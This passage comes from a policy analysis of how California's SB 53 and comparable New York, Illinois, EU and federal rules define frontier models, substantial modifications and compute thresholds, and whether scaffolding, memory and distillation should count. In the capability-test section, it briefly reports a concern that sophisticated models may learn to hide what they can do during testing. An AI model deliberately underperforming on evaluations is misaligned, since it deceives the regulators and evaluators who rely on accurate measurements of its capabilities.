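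The complaint concerned a new model rather than a modification, but OpenAI's defence has an awkward implication for modified models. How long a model can work independently depends partly on its memory, its tools and the loop that restarts it after an error. If GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy in February, better scaffolding could have made it possible later. On OpenAI's reading, the extra safeguards would then have become mandatory even if the weights had not changed.

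Since May, the Frontier Governance Framework has been OpenAI's designated framework under SB 53. The company still uses the Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise separates its compliance framework from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. SB 53 probably doesn't require a company to keep a promise that appears only in its voluntary document. The company could still face a penalty for describing such a promise misleadingly, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

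Developers can also rewrite the binding document. They must review it at least once a year and, after any material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. xAI's December 2025 framework set two numerical limits for deployment. The system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on the MASK test. The parts of xAI's June 2026 framework on accepting risk give no such figures, which makes that framework harder to violate.

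*Silent Revision* (2026) proposes a way to measure how open developers are about such changes. It compares successive versions of twelve developers' frameworks with the companies' accounts of what they revised, and calculates the share of material changes those accounts leave out, called the silent revision rate. If a company made material changes to eight commitments and its account identified six, the rate would be 25 percent. The same method could reveal that a developer had narrowed its test for a substantially modified model without disclosing it.

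### Whistleblowers and smaller models

None of these duties applies to a foundation model below 10^26 operations, for which even incident reports are voluntary. The whistleblower chapter, however, also covers catastrophic risk from smaller models. It applies to any foundation model that a frontier developer develops, stores, uses or deploys, even if the developer did not train it. For example, the chapter could cover the danger if a frontier developer downloaded another company's small model and gave it tools for planning pathogen experiments.

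The chapter protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, they may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the developer's decision to punish them, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision anyway.

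Large frontier developers must also provide an internal channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, and must update the employee who made a report monthly on any investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing in a report.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are the only part of the law that gives the state a dependable way to learn that a small model has become dangerous because of its tools, but they work only if an employee with the required safety responsibilities notices the danger. The engineer who builds a memory feature may see its effects first but may lack those responsibilities. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting violations, but making a small model more dangerous may not be a violation. The chapter does not protect employees of a company that has never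 trained a frontier model, such as the one with a model of 6 × 10^25 operations.

A disclosure doesn't oblige the developer to fix the model. The Attorney General can pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or a state agency, but cannot penalise the developer under SB 53 merely because a model below the threshold is dangerous.

### Who should set the trigger

Because developers define what counts as a substantial modification, they control how often they must report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that companies' frameworks had become fuller but "have weak teeth", sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear decision-making authority. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the act's treatment of reliability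 as vague, partly because the act doesn't require continuous validation or monitoring for drift (gradual changes in a model's behavior).

Outsiders would also have trouble catching a developer that ignored its own criterion. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In the April example, the public would see that the model could now run code, but only the developer would know how much this had raised the model's scores on tests of dangerous capabilities.

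The usual defence of flexibility is that a fixed rule would soon be out of date. Anthropic argues on this ground that federal legislation should not lock in technical approaches "that may not make sense over time". The obvious fixed rules do look poor. Requiring a report for every change to the weights would cover each minor monthly update but not the April tools. A compute test like the EU's one-third presumption would require about 6.7 × 10^25 further operations for a model trained with 2 × 10^26, so it would miss both the April and June changes. A rule based on a rise in benchmark scores could cover both, but lawmakers would have to keep replacing the benchmarks as models reached top scores.

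In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) suggested a more useful trigger, requiring a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability". That wording doesn't depend on a change to the model's weights, so it could cover an agent product built on an existing model. The developer would still have to judge which capabilities were major.

A framework should state its criterion for when a model counts as substantially modified, even though the case against a fixed number is convincing. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they decide, but xAI's frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026 don't do so clearly. Lawmakers could require each developer to state whether new tools, memory and scaffolding count, and which tests it repeats after adding them, without setting the threshold themselves. New York is slightly closer to this because Section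 1421, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles substantially modified models. California's law uses the same phrase for these models but requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" the question. When Section 1421 takes effect on 1 January 2027, New York's new AI office could use its rulemaking power to ask for those details.

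## Reviews and bills of 2026 that could change the definitions

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to review the act's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It only advises the Legislature, so the 10^26 threshold will stay in place unless lawmakers pass another bill. A bill signed in autumn 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

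### The yearly review

Until 1 June 2026, anyone could comment through an online form with a field for each definition. The department may publish the responses with commenters' names but does not appear to have done so. As of 7 August, California's list of required agency reports showed no filing.

Arnold and Bernardo had described two worries about letting an agency change a law's scope, that it might extend the law well beyond what legislators intended and that it might lack the expertise to update a definition properly. They thought regular reviews with set procedures and timelines would ease both. California adopted regular reviews but left the power to change the definitions with the Legislature.

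The review does not include the definitions of "foundation model" and "artificial intelligence model", but the department can still address a model's tools through the definition of a frontier model. The act calls for a definition that applies to foundation models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a smaller model that performs like the leading ones because of its scaffolding is arguably at that frontier. The definition of "artificial intelligence model" also gives some textual support for counting tools, because it contains the word "system".

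*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies disclosing their practices and the government checking what they disclose. On that view, a narrow scope limits evidence as well as duties. The state will get few official reports about smaller models with powerful tools, so it will have little basis for deciding whether to cover them.

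John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. But the training-compute threshold is itself a prescriptive rule, and almost every duty in SB 53 depends on it.

### The criteria

The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations, as well as comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The other criteria are whether people can tell before they train or deploy a model whether the law will cover them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

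If a federal law or regulation defines the same terms, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. SB 53 does not mention the laws of other states.

The table compares the current threshold and several possible changes on four of these criteria. The ratings are judgments about how each change would probably work.

| Definition | Similar to federal or international thresholds | Known in advance | Simple | Outsiders can check |
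|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | Partly; the EU also uses training compute, at a tenth of the amount | Yes, before training | Mostly | Rarely |
| Also count all computing used to run the model | No | No | No | No |
| Also count computing used to write training data | Yes; the EU counts it | Yes, before training | Mostly | Rarely |
| Add a capability test | Partly | Before deployment | Depends on the test | Yes, if the test is public |
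| Restore a derivative category | Partly; the EU has a rule for large modifications | Usually | Only if narrow | Sometimes |

### Counting the computing used to run a model

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote the entry on SB 53 in *Lineage Entries*, a collection of AI definitions by Lenhart, Adams and colleagues. She thinks it is unclear whether the act counts computing used to run a model, including its step-by-step reasoning before it answers. She also warns that the definition may miss scaffolding and groups of small models that can do more together than any one of them alone.

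If all of this computing counted toward the training total, the total would mostly measure how much a model is used. A model that uses 8 × 10^11 operations per token reaches 10^26 operations after 1.25 × 10^14 tokens. A service running that model on a trillion tokens a day would reach 10^26 operations in about four months, while a small company running it on a billion tokens a day would need over 340 years.

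A better measure would be the most compute a product can use on a single job, since a model often does better when it can work for longer. But a million-token job on this model uses less than a hundred-millionth of the training-compute threshold. Lawmakers would need a separate threshold for single jobs, and they have no federal or international one to copy. A developer that publishes its model's weights also can't know how long users will let the model run.

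A narrower change would work much better: California could count the generation of synthetic data in a model's training compute, as the recitals of the EU's AI Act do. This would settle what may be the largest uncertainty in the total. The model in the earlier example that was trained partly on another model's text would then cross the threshold. Developers usually plan how much text to generate, so they could still estimate the total before training. But this change would not address a document store or a tool loop.

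### Adding a capability test

A developer can't run a capability test on a model that doesn't exist yet, but such a test might still meet the criterion of early knowledge. The act refers to what a person can determine before beginning to "train or deploy" a foundation model, so a developer could run the test after training and still know its duties before release.

The federal government already uses such a test, the classified cyber benchmark in the White House order of June 2026. The benchmark might count as federal guidance, which the department must consider. The stronger duty to align may not apply, because an executive order is arguably neither a "law" nor a "regulation". A classified test would also do badly on the other criteria, because developers can't predict the result and outsiders can't check it.

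A public test would be easier to check than training compute, which developers do not have to disclose, because anyone with access to a product could repeat the test. The rules would have to specify the scaffolding, because poor scaffolding can hide most of a model's ability, as it did in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment. Otherwise, a developer could deliberately get a low score by using poor scaffolding. Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation raises a similar concern about the EU's definitions in the collection by Lenhart and colleagues. He writes that some companies may not test their models adequately before release, and that more sophisticated models may learn to hide what they can do.

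The best version would combine the two measures. A developer would know before training that it had to test any model above a lower compute threshold, such as the EU's 10^25 operations. The result would determine whether the model was a frontier model, and the developer would repeat the test after adding major new tools. The company with a model trained at 6 × 10^25 operations would have to run the test, but most small developers would not. Models above 10^26 operations could remain covered automatically, so that a developer couldn't escape the law with a poor score.

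This would be more complicated than the present definition, and more developers would have to spend time and money on it. It would also miss dangerous models trained with less than 10^25 operations. Still, it fits the act's criteria better than any other way of counting gains from retrieval, memory and scaffolding.

### Restoring a derivative category

SB 1047's category of covered model derivatives included copies combined with other software. Restoring it would bring most products built on a frontier model back under the law's definitions. But SB 53 has no duty to test for what other people might build with a model, so the change would have little effect unless lawmakers restored that duty too.

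An original developer would know in advance that its model could have derivatives, because it would know that the model itself was covered. Keeping the category simple is harder. If every combination with software counts, adding a basic chat window creates a derivative. If only combinations that make the model much more capable count, someone has to measure the gain, and the category becomes, in effect, a capability test.

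Placing duties on the companies that build these products would also conflict with the department's instructions, under which the definition of frontier developer should cover only those "who are themselves at the frontier". Unless lawmakers also changed the starting point, the category would still exclude products built on models below the threshold.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, writes that the statute seems to require a company that fine-tunes a published model to count the compute used to train the original. He points out that Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively, might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so Airbnb and a regulator may both be unable to tell whether Airbnb qualifies.

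Curl is probably right about the model's total compute, but the rest of the argument doesn't follow as easily. If the definition counts only a developer's own compute, Airbnb would be a frontier developer only if its customer-service work took more than 10^26 operations.

He recommends that the department count the computing used to train the original model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The department can only recommend this change, contrary to Curl's description of its powers. He wants to exclude Airbnb without letting companies such as Cursor and Harvey, which make AI products for programmers and lawyers, avoid the law through fine-tuning. If the own-compute reading is right, the law already excludes Airbnb, and the proposal would mainly bring in AI companies that build on other people's models.

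The proposal would close the gap that arises when two unrelated companies each do half the training of a frontier model. But "substantial" would have to be defined, and the original model's compute would often be unknown. A company that added only tools and memory would still not be covered, because it would not have trained anything.

Curl also suggests that the department may need to count a "teacher" model's training compute when a developer distills it into a smaller "student". The choice of what to count makes an enormous difference. Suppose a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, with 400 billion active parameters, writes 100 billion tokens of text for a student with 30 billion parameters:

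- The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^22 operations.
- Generating the text takes 8 × 10^22 operations, so counting it as synthetic data brings the total to about 10^23, a thousandth of the threshold.
- Adding the teacher's training compute brings the total to just over 2 × 10^26, which makes the student a frontier model.

Under Curl's approach, every model distilled from a frontier model would be a frontier model, however small or weak. The law would also need to set a minimum amount of model output for training to count as distillation. Otherwise, a few AI-written web pages in a data set could make a new model count as distilled from a model its developer had never used.

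### The European one-third rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of the modified model, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

If the original model was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 2 × 10^25. A downstream company would reach it by training a model with 400 billion active parameters on about 8.3 trillion more tokens. If the company uses another 6 × 10^25 operations, as in the earlier example of two unrelated companies, it becomes a provider in Europe. Under the own-compute reading of California's law, neither company is a frontier developer.

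The European rule can be more lenient than California's when the original model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations to train, because a third of that compute is then above California's threshold of 10^26. If the original model took 5 × 10^26 operations, for example, a third is about 1.7 × 10^26. A company that fine-tuned it with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in California but would not meet the Commission's usual test.

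Under the guidelines, a downstream company that can neither learn nor estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. For a model in the EU's systemic-risk category, which starts at 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. California could copy this fallback if it decided to regulate large fine-tunes.

The one-third rule does not cover retrieval, memory or scaffolding, because they use no training compute. A company can therefore rebuild everything around a model without becoming the provider of a modified model. The AI Act has separate rules for systems. Anna Lenhart, in the same collection as Bogen, explains that a product using a general-purpose model may be "high-risk" depending on its purpose. A tool for choosing job applicants might qualify because it is used in hiring, whether or not a document store made it more capable.

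Adams notes that the Commission can revise its guidelines much more easily than legislators can amend the AI Act. California chose the slower process for its thresholds, so even a small correction to the definitions requires a new statute.

### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law uses the same 10^26 threshold as California and New York, and the same rule for adding compute from later training. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls its threshold definitions "materially identical" to those of the other two states. Gains from retrieval, memory and scaffolding therefore raise the same questions under the Illinois law.

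Lawmakers had considered a different definition of a frontier developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 19 May, added two sentences to it about modified models. Under the first, the original developer would not count as a frontier developer when someone unaffiliated with it made a "modified or derivative version" of its model. Under the second, the unaffiliated person would count as one if they met the definition's requirements for the new version.

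This was nearly the reverse of SB 1047, which would have held the original developer responsible for most derivatives, and close to what the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had requested for SB 53. Read literally, the first sentence could have released a developer from the entire law as soon as anyone fine-tuned its model. The drafters presumably meant only to release the developer from responsibility for the modified version.

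The second sentence would have left open whose computing counts. It referred back to a definition that requires someone to train a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" and lacks California's clause about what "the person has used". A fine-tuner could still have argued that only its own computing mattered, but with less support from the text than in California.

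The amendment could also have created a new gap for tools. If a downloaded model with added memory counted as a "derivative version", the original developer would not have been responsible for it. The company that added the memory would not have been a frontier developer either, because it had trained nothing. The definition in the engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed, contains neither sentence as published by the Illinois General Assembly, and Latham & Watkins's description suggests that the final law omits them too.

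Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes Michigan's House Bill 4668, which is based on spending rather than training compute. The bill would cover any entity that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on one model. Depending on what counts as spending on a model, money spent on scaffolding might help bring a company under the bill. The foundation argues that a flexible scope would help keep state rules consistent until Congress acts. The rules in California, New York and Illinois are already consistent, and adding a capability test in California alone would make them inconsistent.

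### Newsom's order and the November proposals

On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, his office announced proposals that could make the 10^26 threshold much less important.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, proposes that the state set baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". It also proposes independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. Taken literally, the standards would apply to the company with a model trained at 6 × 10^25 operations, and testing at deployment could measure what the model does with its tools attached. But the announcement also refers to "powerful AI models" without giving a threshold,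 so the eventual law might cover far fewer companies than "all" implies.

One of the proposals, which depends directly on capability, would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes this as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. To do that, a model must be able to write code, run experiments and keep track of the results, which depends partly on its scaffolding. A model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations could in principle qualify.

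These are recommendations, and the Legislature would have to enact at least the broadest of them. Newsom has already signed two more limited bills. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The governor's office says both cover "AI systems and models", so an assessor could examine a whole product, but it does not mention any change to SB 53's definition of a frontier model.

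New York's proposed second RAISE Act will raise the same question, as will the proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker have announced in California. If either bill uses the existing definition of a frontier model, any new powers it creates will apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Federal standards and preemption

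Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by 1 September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have prepared for one by letting developers follow certain federal standards in place of state duties. A state agency must first decide that the federal standard is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. This option covers only critical safety incident reporting in California and New York, but in Illinois it also covers safety frameworks and independent audits.

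The option does not change who is a frontier developer. A company below the compute threshold gains no state duties, even if a federal rule covers its products. The option could have a larger effect on a company that is already a frontier developer, because once it chooses the federal standard, failing to meet that standard violates state law. If the federal standard also required reports about smaller models with dangerous tools, a state might be able to enforce that requirement against the company.

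A federal statute could also displace the state definitions entirely. Congress could include an express preemption clause, which would override the state laws it named or described. Without one, a court could still find that federal law left no room for the state laws, which is known as implied preemption. Morrison Foerster thinks the provisions on federal standards make implied preemption less likely because they reduce the conflict between state and federal rules. Those provisions would not protect the state laws from an express preemption clause.

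Congress could also lead California to change its definitions without preempting them. If Congress adopted a definition of frontier models based on tested capability, the Department of Technology would have to recommend that California align with it, as far as was consistent with SB 53's purposes. The Legislature could then accept or reject the recommendation.
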